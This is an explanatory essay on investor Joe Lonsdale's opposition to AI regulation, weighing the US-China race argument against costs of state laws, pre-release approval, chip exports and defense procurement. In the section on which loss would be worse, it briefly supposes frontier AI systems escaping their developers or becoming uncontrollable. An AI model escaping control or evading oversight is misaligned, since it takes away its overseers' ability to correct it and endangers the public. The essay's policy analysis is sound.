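# Joe Lonsdale on AI regulation and competition with China

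## Who Joe Lonsdale is and what he has said about AI rules

Joe Lonsdale is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded Palantir, which makes software that armies, government agencies and businesses use to combine and analyze their data. He also founded the investment firm 8VC and chairs the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas. Since early 2025 he has argued in essays and interviews that many of the rules American lawmakers propose for artificial intelligence would burden the country's companies, protect the largest ones from competition and weaken the United States against China. He owns stakes in AI and defense firms, and he backs a campaign to elect lawmakers who want lighter regulation.

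### Companies, investments and politics

In a December 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Lonsdale sorted AI investment into five levels: chips, data centers, the companies that build models, the software that other firms use to deploy those models, and businesses that apply AI to ordinary services such as medical billing, logistics or insurance. He said most of his own work was at the last level. He put wages in the American services economy at about $5 trillion and thought existing AI could double productivity in areas accounting for some $2 trillion of that. His example was a health care billing company, part-owned by his firm, with margins of about 56 percent in a business where he considered 15 to 25 percent normal. These are an investor's figures for his own portfolio, but they show where his interests lie. A firm that uses AI for billing or insurance across many states is directly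 affected by state AI laws, even if it never trains a large model.

At that time he thought a new model company was a bad bet for almost anyone except Elon Musk. He has since bought into an established one, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a CNBC interview of June 9, 2026, transcribed as *Joe Lonsdale on SpaceX* (2026), he said he had invested in both Anthropic and SpaceX, which he regards as key AI infrastructure. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the Anthropic stake as small and names the weapons maker Anduril among the defense firms he has backed. Three of the six billion-dollar startups that Lonsdale counted as his own in 2024 were in defense. He also moves in military circles. The Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, the transcript of a 2025 panel on using AI to gain an advantage over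 China, lists him beside a Pentagon under secretary and the admiral who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

The Cicero Institute concentrates on state policy. In his mid-2025 essay *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, Lonsdale wrote that Cicero had been advising state lawmakers on how to protect innovation as they considered draft AI bills. At the same time, he asks Congress to remove much of AI policy from state control. Cicero also has contact with the White House. At its 2025 awards event, Lonsdale recorded *Inside the White House and the AI Race*, an episode of his podcast with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director.

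Lonsdale's electoral money goes through Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports candidates favorable to the AI industry. Its main group is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network started in August 2025 with $100 million, and its main backers were Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, listed Lonsdale among the other supporters, with the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway. The founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority." The second aim reflects the race framing, which treats AI policy mainly as a contest that either the United States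 or China will win.

Leading the Future does not require its candidates to reject regulation. Axios reported in *Scoop: Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* that the group endorsed three House Democrats who had all called for AI rules of some kind. The group says its main goal is to elect people from either party who favor a federal policy over a state-by-state one, so it seems to choose candidates more by which government they think should write AI rules than by whether they want rules.

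The super PAC's federal filing for the second quarter of 2026 showed $31.5 million in cash on hand, after it had just sent $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big PAC and American Mission PAC. The four safety-side super PACs covered in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* held roughly $2.5 million combined at the same date. That comparison slightly understates the safety side's resources, because the nonprofit Public First Action backs three of the four and had put nearly $10 million into one of them during the quarter.

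Public First Action had received $20 million from Anthropic. Lonsdale thus owns part of a company that funds opponents of the network he supports. People at OpenAI have also funded both sides. The company's president is a main backer of Leading the Future, while employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together gave more than $2 million to an opposing super PAC.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

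Congress has passed no general AI law, and state legislators have stepped in, proposing more than a thousand AI bills in a year by Lonsdale's count. Most state bills never become law, so this count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of the burden on companies. Lonsdale and the industry call the prospect of different AI laws in up to fifty states a patchwork. They want preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *Who Regulates AI*, from Andreessen Horowitz's policy newsletter, makes the industry's case that conflicting state laws burden startups most while competitors in China gain ground.

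Preemption can replace state rules with a federal standard or remove them without a replacement. The proposal that came closest to passing in 2025 would have done the second. The House passed a version of the "One Big Beautiful Bill," a large budget act, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas offered a provision that used federal modernization funds to induce states to hold off on regulating. The moratorium failed in the Senate amid opposition from both parties. Supporters tried again that autumn, when a House Republican leader suggested adding it to the annual defense bill. Some Republican state leaders also objected. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, attributes the whole effort to "conservative ideology, cash, and China."

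President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, intended to limit state regulation of AI on the ground that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism*, 2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The guest in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) was the law professor Olivier Sylvain, who had already predicted in print that the order would fail in court.

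A separate argument broke out in 2026 over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In May the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a government veto over new models before their release. Both critics and supporters compare this kind of pre-release approval to the way the Food and Drug Administration clears medicines. Participants in a discussion published by Lawfare said the change of mood followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and they thought the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make such vetting compulsory. The New York Times report was awkward for people in Lonsdale's camp. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, praised the president's plan for a national framework but warned that bureaucrats would hold AI back as they had held back promising drugs. In June Trump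 instead issued an order that set up a voluntary evaluation process and disclaimed any licensing regime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, doubted that the process was as voluntary as the order's text suggests.

A federal approval rule could still delay a release even though it would be the same in all fifty states, so preemption does not settle this argument.

### What he has said, by date

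Lonsdale made his main statements on AI rules between February 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Some of the source pages are undated, so their dates are inferred from the events they mention.

- Mid-February 2025, Fox News. In an essay for Fox News (2025), written as Vice President JD Vance was leaving an AI summit in Paris, Lonsdale attacked bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado that dealt with "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk" systems. He blamed a federally funded nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, for spreading them, and called for "targeted, minimal interventions — if any at all."
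- Mid-2025, his own blog. Lonsdale supported the Cruz provision in the "Big Beautiful Bill" despite what he described as a general wariness of power in Washington. He treats the provision as still pending, so he wrote before the Senate dropped the moratorium that summer.
- Late 2025 and May 2026, CNBC. He took up AI rules in two interviews on the business channel, the later one in the month of the reports about a government veto. A profile based on his recent appearances, published with *Joe Lonsdale on SpaceX*, gives his position in summary: government review could become politicized, and any national rules should be limited and targeted.
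- June 9, 2026, CNBC. Lonsdale opposed the idea that the government should take stakes in AI companies, and asked for faster permitting and more power plants. He also complained of "dumb regulations" and of resistance to data centers.
- August 2026, the Daily Wire. He told Bair, in *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, that the country should not give up its lead in AI. He also wanted audits of the government's own use of the technology, which he called "potentially authoritarian" in the wrong hands. The interview appeared by August 31.
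- September 25, 2026, Austin. At a Reuters event Lonsdale called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly controlling policy. The heads of both companies had called that month for slower development of the most advanced models.
- October 2, 2026, his podcast. Lonsdale released a conversation with two Anthropic employees, Sholto Douglas and Nicholas Marwell, that covered the risks of AI, open-source models and regulatory capture, the process by which regulation comes to serve the established firms it is meant to restrain.

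The groups he blames changed somewhat over these twenty months. In 2025 he blamed the Biden administration, activist nonprofits and the big established technology companies. In the Fox News essay he accused those companies of quietly maneuvering for state rules, which he expected them to profit from. By September 2026 he was complaining about two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both times he suspected that regulation helps big firms, but he also made some allowance for real danger. "Safety is a real thing," he told the Austin audience, and Brock reported that in the same session he praised Anthropic and said he was proud to be an investor.

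Lonsdale brings up China less consistently. In the blog essay, he gave it one sentence and added that the case for preemption would hold "even without the China factor."

### Different rules under one name

Lonsdale's objections to AI regulation cover measures that have little in common except that they concern AI, and so does the phrase "AI safety rules" as people use it in this dispute.

In his Fox News essay, Lonsdale criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination, which address automated systems that treat people worse because of race, sex or a similar trait. These laws usually apply to "high-risk" uses, where software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. They impose costs on firms that build or use such systems, including small ones of the sort Lonsdale funds, but don't directly affect whether a laboratory may train a more powerful model. He blurs this distinction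 a little in his blog essay, where he objects to fifty systems "regulating the math behind AI." That is an odd description of a law about hiring decisions, though a fairer one of a law that sets duties for how developers design and test their systems.

Limits on AI in schools and health care similarly apply to individual services. For example, a state might restrict automated tutoring or bar insurers from using software alone to deny a claim. Lonsdale expects personalized education and medical breakthroughs to be among AI's main benefits. His usual example of a business harmed by the patchwork of state rules is a medical startup that cannot afford lawyers in dozens of states.

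Data center moratoriums are about land, electricity and noise. A town or state that stops construction is regulating buildings, and the residents who ask for it may have no opinion about AI models. Lonsdale partly agrees with these residents. In the interview with Bair, he said he wanted operators to supply their own energy and build away from neighborhoods, but he dismissed the complaint about water use as a "fake issue."

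Of these, government review of frontier models is the closest to what AI researchers usually mean by safety, which is preventing a very capable system from doing large-scale harm. The review would apply to the handful of companies that build such models. It would affect the medical startup only indirectly, as a customer waiting for the next release.

Lonsdale's claim that regulation slows American companies could easily be true of one of these measures and false of another. A moratorium on data centers limits the country's computing power, and pre-release approval can delay a model for as long as the review takes. A discrimination law mostly adds legal and testing costs for firms that use a finished model. Preemption, the remedy he favors, could override state discrimination laws, but it would probably not affect a county's zoning decisions and would not prevent a review that the federal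 government itself requires.

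## The argument that regulation would give China the lead

In his late-2025 CNBC interview, Lonsdale objected to separate AI agencies in every state. According to an automated summary of the broadcast, he said they would mean "China's gonna win." In an essay a few months earlier, he made a much weaker claim, writing only that Beijing "would love to see an AI mess in the United States," and based his case on benefits at home, "even without the China factor." His case therefore depends less on China than the interview suggests, and a critic who refuted the China argument would still have to answer the one about domestic benefits.

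Lonsdale has not set the argument out step by step. The following is a reconstruction, not his own wording. It needs four premises:

1. The American lead is small enough to lose.
2. The proposed rules would slow American firms materially.
3. China will not bear a similar burden.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

All four premises must hold for the conclusion to follow. How much a rule slows firms and what harm it prevents also depend on the specific rule.

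### How large the American lead is

Lonsdale gives no figure for the lead in his essay. David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who makes much the same argument, put it at "only six to nine months" in June 2026 and concluded that "every month counts," as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. He was arguing against pre-release approval, an "FDA for AI."

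Comparisons of public models show a shorter lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and counted the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score as Kimi 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in this category. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months.

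These figures exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American labs hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lead is longer than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the common unit, but it is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*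 (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

Two data centers are too few to establish national totals, but chip production also suggests that the United States leads in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. The best counterargument on this point, reported by Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, is that China's huge buildout of power plants could help it narrow the gap. But more power helps only if there are chips to use it, and China is short of chips.

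To explain why Chinese models are only a few months behind, Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three American sources that Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside China, and the outputs of American models, used to train their own. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs acted against all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine.

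If this explanation is right, the lead is small mainly because American technology leaks, and it shrank while Congress had passed no general AI law. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, and Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that an advantage that disappears so quickly does not justify giving up safeguards. Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from the narrow gap. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and it took first place in a front-end coding comparison, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with data center bans and proposals for federal approval, Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. On the broader index that Raschka used, the same model was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

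The United States could lose its small lead over China in public models, but its lead in computing power is too large to lose until at least 2028, unless it sells computing power to China.

### What the rules would cost American firms

Lonsdale makes this argument mostly by analogy. In the essay, he wrote that EU regulations "have all but killed the sector in Europe" and that dozens of state bills copy them. He also credited America's success with the internet to light federal regulation. a16z stated the industry's version of the argument: "Fragmentation at home means losing ground abroad." None of these statements includes an estimate of how much regulation would slow American AI development.

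Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks good rules often speed up innovation. He cites 80 percent growth in European AI investment, and a federal pilot program in which 67 percent of participants found that a risk-management framework streamlined their processes. Someone defending Lonsdale might put little weight on either figure, because fast growth can start from a low base and firms that volunteer for a pilot may already have wanted a framework.

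In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety regulation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He looked at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state bills that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help someone hack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he gave for training a model of the GPT-6 generation. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent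 of the training cost. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

This is a rough estimate by someone who favors safety rules, and its largest component comes from private conversations. But it would have to be far off for these particular bills to threaten the lead.

But Alexander excludes laws on algorithmic discrimination from his estimate, and he thinks Colorado's AI Act could do real damage. It requires institutions that use AI to make decisions to conduct yearly impact assessments, notify the people affected and give them a right of appeal. This would be a nuisance for a giant developer, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all, and a startup selling to such businesses might fail. Alexander also thinks China hopes to win by applying AI more widely, putting somewhat weaker models to work in factories,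 schools and drones while America's better models answer questions in a data center. Lonsdale, who invests mostly in firms that apply AI, began by attacking the Colorado law in early 2025, and his argument holds up better there than when he extends it to frontier safety rules.

### From percentages to months

Alexander's figure of "1 to 2 percent" is the added cost of training a model, not a slowdown in time. A 2 percent slower pace would mean losing about a week a year. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he considers worth one to two years. If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best, instead of 10 times.

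Converting that to time also requires assuming that each equal multiplication of computing power corresponds to an equal amount of time. The loss is then log₁₀(10/9.8), or about 0.9 percent, of one to two years, which is three to six days. It recurs each year only if costs keep rising.

Alexander also considers the possibility that he is badly wrong and that ten rules each add 10 percent to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold. The table compares these cases with a three-month wait for government approval, a round number chosen for illustration.

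| Assumed burden | Lead lost | Share of a six-to-nine-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training costs 2 percent more | 3 to 6 days, once | 1 to 4 percent |
| Progress is 2 percent slower | about a week each year | 3 to 4 percent each year |
| Training costs twice as much | about 4 to 7 months, once | 40 percent to all of it |
| Each release waits three months | 3 months | a third to a half |

The best public American model leads the best public Chinese one by 93 days on Raschka's index, so a three-month wait would use up nearly all of that lead. Sacks has a point here, and it is the strongest argument for Lonsdale's opposition to a government veto.

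Even so, the table probably overstates the effect of a wait. A company could train its next model while regulators examined the last one, so every release would come three months late but the delays would not add up. The company's own researchers might use the finished model in the meantime, and Chinese developers who learn from the outputs of American models would have to wait for them too. A rule that stopped training or barred internal use would reduce the American lead far more than one that only held back sales. The conversion does not work for a law like Colorado's, because the burden falls on adoption, and nobody has a sensible way to express a hospital's reluctance to buy software as months of lead.

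### Chip exports as a comparison

Chip sales to China could reduce the American lead by far more than a few days. Export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, account for much of the gap in computing power. Alexander reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio falls to 10, and with direct sales of advanced chips it falls to about 2. If the overall advantage also fell from tenfold to twofold, the United States would lose eight to seventeen months of its lead, using the conversion above.

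According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also want to sell China chips, and he names Sacks. In his statement to Axios, Sacks did list a "pro-export vision" among the things that would win the race. Lonsdale seems to have taken no public position on chip sales to China. His podcast with Michael Kratsios of the White House covered how to "persuade other nations to adopt U.S. tech over Chinese," as Lonsdale put it, but selling to allies is a separate question. It would be useful to ask him, because wanting to loosen chip controls while protecting the U.S. lead needs an explanation that supporting both deregulation and strict controls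 does not.

Supporters of exports say that sales keep China dependent on American chips and give it less reason to develop its own. Alexander answers that China has long taken foreign technology and built its own versions anyway. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) raises a more moderate doubt about the controls, concluding that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home. Even a delay would be valuable if, as Sacks says, every month counts.

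The policy remains unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and robustly enforcing the controls on chips and compute, but considers a middle path more likely than either. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while it protects loopholes that China can exploit. They write for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank on the right, so this complaint does not come only from people who want more AI safety rules.

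### China's own rules

Sacks wrote of the Kimi K3 release that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules." That is true, but China has its own rules, and some are stricter than anything in American law. Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace these rules in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. A 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms required platforms to explain their algorithms, give users control over personalization and promote "positive energy." A second, in force from January 2023, required companies to label AI-generated content, register users of deepfake services under their real names and get approval for synthetic media tools. The internet regulator also built a mandatory registry of algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI.

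These rules protect the Communist Party's control of information. They do little about the dangers that American safety bills address, but complying with them still slows companies down.

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in how heavily China regulates. The leadership loosens control when it feels technologically behind, as it did after ChatGPT appeared, and tightens it when it feels strong. In the confident years before ChatGPT, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted Ant Group's stock market listing. In April 2023 the regulator proposed requiring developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version that July was softer.

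This is mixed evidence for Lonsdale's side. A government that drops rules when it falls behind is the kind of competitor he warns about. But the better Chinese AI becomes, the more likely Beijing is to restrain it, and in mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan thought that China's new confidence and its weak economy were pulling policy in opposite directions.

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios pointed out that American regulators could not directly stop a Chinese lab from publishing an open-weight model, which governments and companies could then download and modify.

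The problem is sharper for an outright slowdown, a question that became prominent in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a country considering a pause must also get serious about reciprocal Chinese restraint. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed the same problem with Thomas Wright, as well as whether fears of runaway AI overshadow more immediate threats. Even Pause AI, the most extreme group that Alexander considers, asks mainly for a treaty that China would sign too. He adds that if America took safety seriously, that might strengthen the people in China who want more of it. This is plausible, but he gives no example of it happening.

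### Which loss would be worse

Even if a rule did reduce the United States' lead over China, Lonsdale's argument would hold only if that loss outweighed the harms the rule prevents. That comparison depends largely on the military uses of the lead, but some of the harms have little to do with China.

In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares AI regulation to pollution control. Nobody would suspend the Clean Air Act until China passed one, he observes, because the law reduces harm to Americans whatever China does. He applies the same reasoning to fraud, libel and trespass involving AI. He would also create a federal AI commission that builds on existing law, perhaps with new protections for property and cybersecurity. He says the commission should address serious domestic risks, leave desirable innovation alone and avoid endangering American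 interests. A badly designed cybersecurity rule, for instance, could hold back the AI that defends against attacks.

Lonsdale would accept part of this, since his essay leaves states free to prosecute crimes that involve AI, but he would disagree about the commission. Sunstein's argument is strongest for ordinary harms. A reader, Matt Reardon, made the best reply in a comment beneath the article. He wrote that AI may become winner-take-all once it passes some threshold, and that the rules now in dispute are meant to prevent catastrophe. Such rules restrict the same work that might decide the race. A country regulating air pollution can weigh marginal costs against marginal benefits, but nobody knows where the AI threshold is or whether it exists.

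Abiri addresses that harder case by accepting national security as the test and arguing that deregulation fails it. In the near term, he expects weaker safeguards to help adversaries carry out cyberattacks and automate disinformation on a large scale. In the medium term, frontier models could guide modestly equipped groups in making biological weapons. In the long term, countries racing to build systems more capable than people could deploy ones they cannot control, and winning the race would not protect a country from a system it had built itself.

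This is hard to combine with his argument that AI capabilities spread within months. If they do, an American rule protects against misuse only until a comparable foreign model appears. A terrorist whom Claude refuses could turn to an open-weight model about three months later. The rule would still reduce accidents inside American labs and harms from the products Americans mostly use, but Lonsdale's side can fairly object that it would be weaker against the biological threat than Abiri suggests.

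Some safety rules avoid the trade-off because they protect the lead directly. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights, and Alexander points out that the security that stops a dangerous model from escaping also keeps out Chinese spies. Location tags on chips, another safety proposal, would make smuggling harder. Alexander even says it is too early to know whether safety regulation would slow America relative to China or speed it up. That seems too generous for pre-release approval, given the months at stake, but it is quite plausible for rules on model security, since stealing a finished model would save China the whole cost of training it.

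## Defense technology, industry and the claim of Chinese influence

Lonsdale wants an American lead in AI to give the country a stronger military and a bigger industrial economy. His military proposals are mostly about how the Pentagon buys weapons and have little to do with AI safety rules. The industrial growth he hopes for depends on electricity and data centers. Many Americans now oppose data centers, and he blames part of that opposition on China.

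### How the Pentagon buys weapons

In January 2025 Lonsdale published *America Needs Better Defense Acquisition*, an essay he wrote with John Noonan, a defense lobbyist. They argued that federal procurement favors traditional contractors and keeps newer defense technology firms from growing, according to Moore (2026) in *Lonsdale Nonprofit Lobbies on Defense Policy Tied to His Investments*, an article for the investigative site Sludge. Their examples included two of Lonsdale's own companies, Palantir and Anduril.

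In an essay for the online magazine Pirate Wires, Lonsdale and several collaborators blame the failures of defense procurement on a habit of central planning, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Broken defense procurement is holding back American military readiness* (2025). Each failure shocks Congress, and the bureaucracy responds with more reports and reviews, which cause the next delay. Their best example is the Constellation-class frigate. Congress wanted the Navy to buy a proven design quickly, but officials added so many requirements that the share of the ship that matched the original fell from 85 percent to less than 15 percent. The Pentagon is also the only domestic customer, so a contractor can perform badly and still keep a program that officials want, but a startup may spend $2 million a month on payroll while it waits for a decision.

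Their proposals include making the military services compete with one another, cutting back the federal purchasing rulebook, and giving industry a problem to solve instead of hundreds of specifications.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. According to TBPN Digest, the Army spent ten years trying to buy a new handgun and got nothing, but the Army chose a SIG Sauer pistol in January 2017. The summary also says that fewer than a dozen American defense startups have reached a billion-dollar valuation, compared with more than 2,500 in other sectors, and attributes the difference to procurement. A market with one customer might produce few such companies even if that customer bought well.

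Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had made a similar case in October 2024, with more emphasis on China. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), he said the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and called for speed and deregulation at the Pentagon. He traced the trouble to the "Last Supper," a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon officials warned contractors about coming cuts. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) recounts that the officials told them the shrinking budget could not sustain every company in the sector. In *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), a former Pentagon adviser calls the technology investors' version of this history convenient but inaccurate.

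The Stimson Center's *‘Goldplating’ — Not Speed — is the Real Problem in Weapons Acquisition* accepts that the process needs streamlining but attributes most overruns to programs that are poorly conceived because the military assumes more technology is always better. The frigate fits this explanation at least as well as Lonsdale's. If the Stimson Center is right, faster purchasing would sometimes just mean buying a bad design sooner.

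The government has already begun to do much of what Lonsdale asked for. In November 2025 the Pentagon started overhauling its acquisitions process to make room for commercial firms and reward programs that stay on budget and on schedule. In *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, the law firm Steptoe expects the changes to help new companies but not to fix supply chains or existing monopolies. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced that Maven, Palantir's command-and-control system, would become a program of record, which secures its funding for years. That month the Army also combined its Anduril contracts into one worth up to $20 billion over ten years, according to The Nightly's *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX*. Neither the Maven decision nor the Anduril contract depended on Congress overriding state AI laws.

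### Drones, Ukraine and human accountability

In May 2026 Lonsdale argued for cheap interceptors and mass-produced drones. The usual argument for such weapons is that a defender who fires million-dollar missiles at drones worth a few tens of thousands of dollars each may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Better AI helps a cheap interceptor find its target, but the country also needs factories that can make thousands of interceptors. Lonsdale has a financial stake in drone defense, since his defense investments include Epirus, which makes microwave weapons for disabling drones.

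Ukraine has tested these ideas in war. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quoted Lonsdale as saying of Ukrainian companies, "We're partnering very closely with them," at the Reuters event in Austin in September 2026. He also insisted that humans be accountable for autonomous weapons.

Lonsdale's condition of accountability is weaker than a requirement for human control, because a commander can be answerable for a strike even if software chose the target and nobody approved it beforehand. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons went somewhat further, requiring designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," though it did not specify what levels are appropriate. Lonsdale's condition would still rule out the excuse that no person is to blame because the machine made the decision.

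### Whether civilian AI rules reach military systems

The state laws that Lonsdale first attacked hardly affect weapons. Colorado's AI Act governs decisions about people, and the text enacted in 2024 also exempts work under a Defense Department contract, unless the system helps make decisions about someone's job or housing. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and neither law covers an interceptor or a drone.

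Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security. Weapons covered by exemptions like these have little such oversight to dismantle.

Civilian rules can still affect the military indirectly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir supplies militaries with large language models. The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army, so a rule that delayed its release could also delay the military product, unless lawmakers exempted government use. Limits on data centers could reduce the computing power available for both civilian and military use. Lonsdale's military argument therefore has some force against pre-release approval and data center moratoriums, but very little against a law on hiring software.

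### The industrial race

"You don't want to lose the industrial race," Lonsdale told Bair in August 2026. "You don't want a weak country." He said American power generation, transmission and industrial output rose for generations, stalled for 30 to 50 years, and are now growing again because of demand from AI. He expects more power and production to make almost everything cheaper, including health care.

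Lonsdale's dates are too early for electricity, since American generation kept rising until about 2007 and then stayed roughly flat for well over a decade. But he is right that AI has given companies a strong reason to build power plants again. Whether this makes electricity cheaper depends on timing, because a data center adds to demand as soon as it opens, while a new power plant can take years to build. Lonsdale says data center operators should bring their own energy. If they do, his prediction could come true without raising the neighbors' electricity bills.

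China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, gave the figures in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* (2026). China had 3.96 billion kilowatts of capacity at the end of March 2026, up 15.5 percent in a year. The increase, about 530 million kilowatts, equals roughly 40 percent of total US capacity. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce far less than their rated maximum over a year, but the difference in pace is still very large.

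Leamer also credits data center investment with 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This probably overstates the boom's importance to the economy, because companies import much of the equipment and GDP includes only domestic production.

China is short of advanced chips, and canceling a server farm in Virginia does not give it any more of them unless the United States then sells it the chips. This also weakens the claim in Leamer's main argument that whenever Americans don't build a server farm, China gets to build it first. The more defensible half of his argument is that canceling projects may still slow American AI.

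### Chinese messages and Chinese money

Local opposition is an obstacle for the industry. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion in projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed over two years, a figure Leamer cites. *In Race for AI Data Center Dominance, China Fans Disinformation in America* (Fu, 2026) reports that, by the same group's count, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

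Lonsdale told Bair that the demonization of data centers was "obviously, China spending a lot of money on TikTok." He added that people also have other reasons for distrust, and that "we should deal with those reasons."

There is good evidence that Chinese state media criticize American data centers. Leamer quotes Global Times on the centers' energy consumption and China Daily on rising electricity bills, and says the broadcaster CGTN has run videos on the same theme. However, he doesn't show any payments to American groups, and he doesn't mention TikTok. He calls some local groups' talking points "indistinguishable" from those of Global Times, but residents whose bills have risen could complain about them without Chinese influence.

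There is also evidence of covert propaganda. Fu reports that Chinese operators used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT and had it produce English-language comic strips and comments blaming data centers for higher household bills. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, describes such efforts as ineffective bot farms run by tiny organizations, and thinks the way some of them behave makes it unlikely that the Chinese Communist Party directs them.

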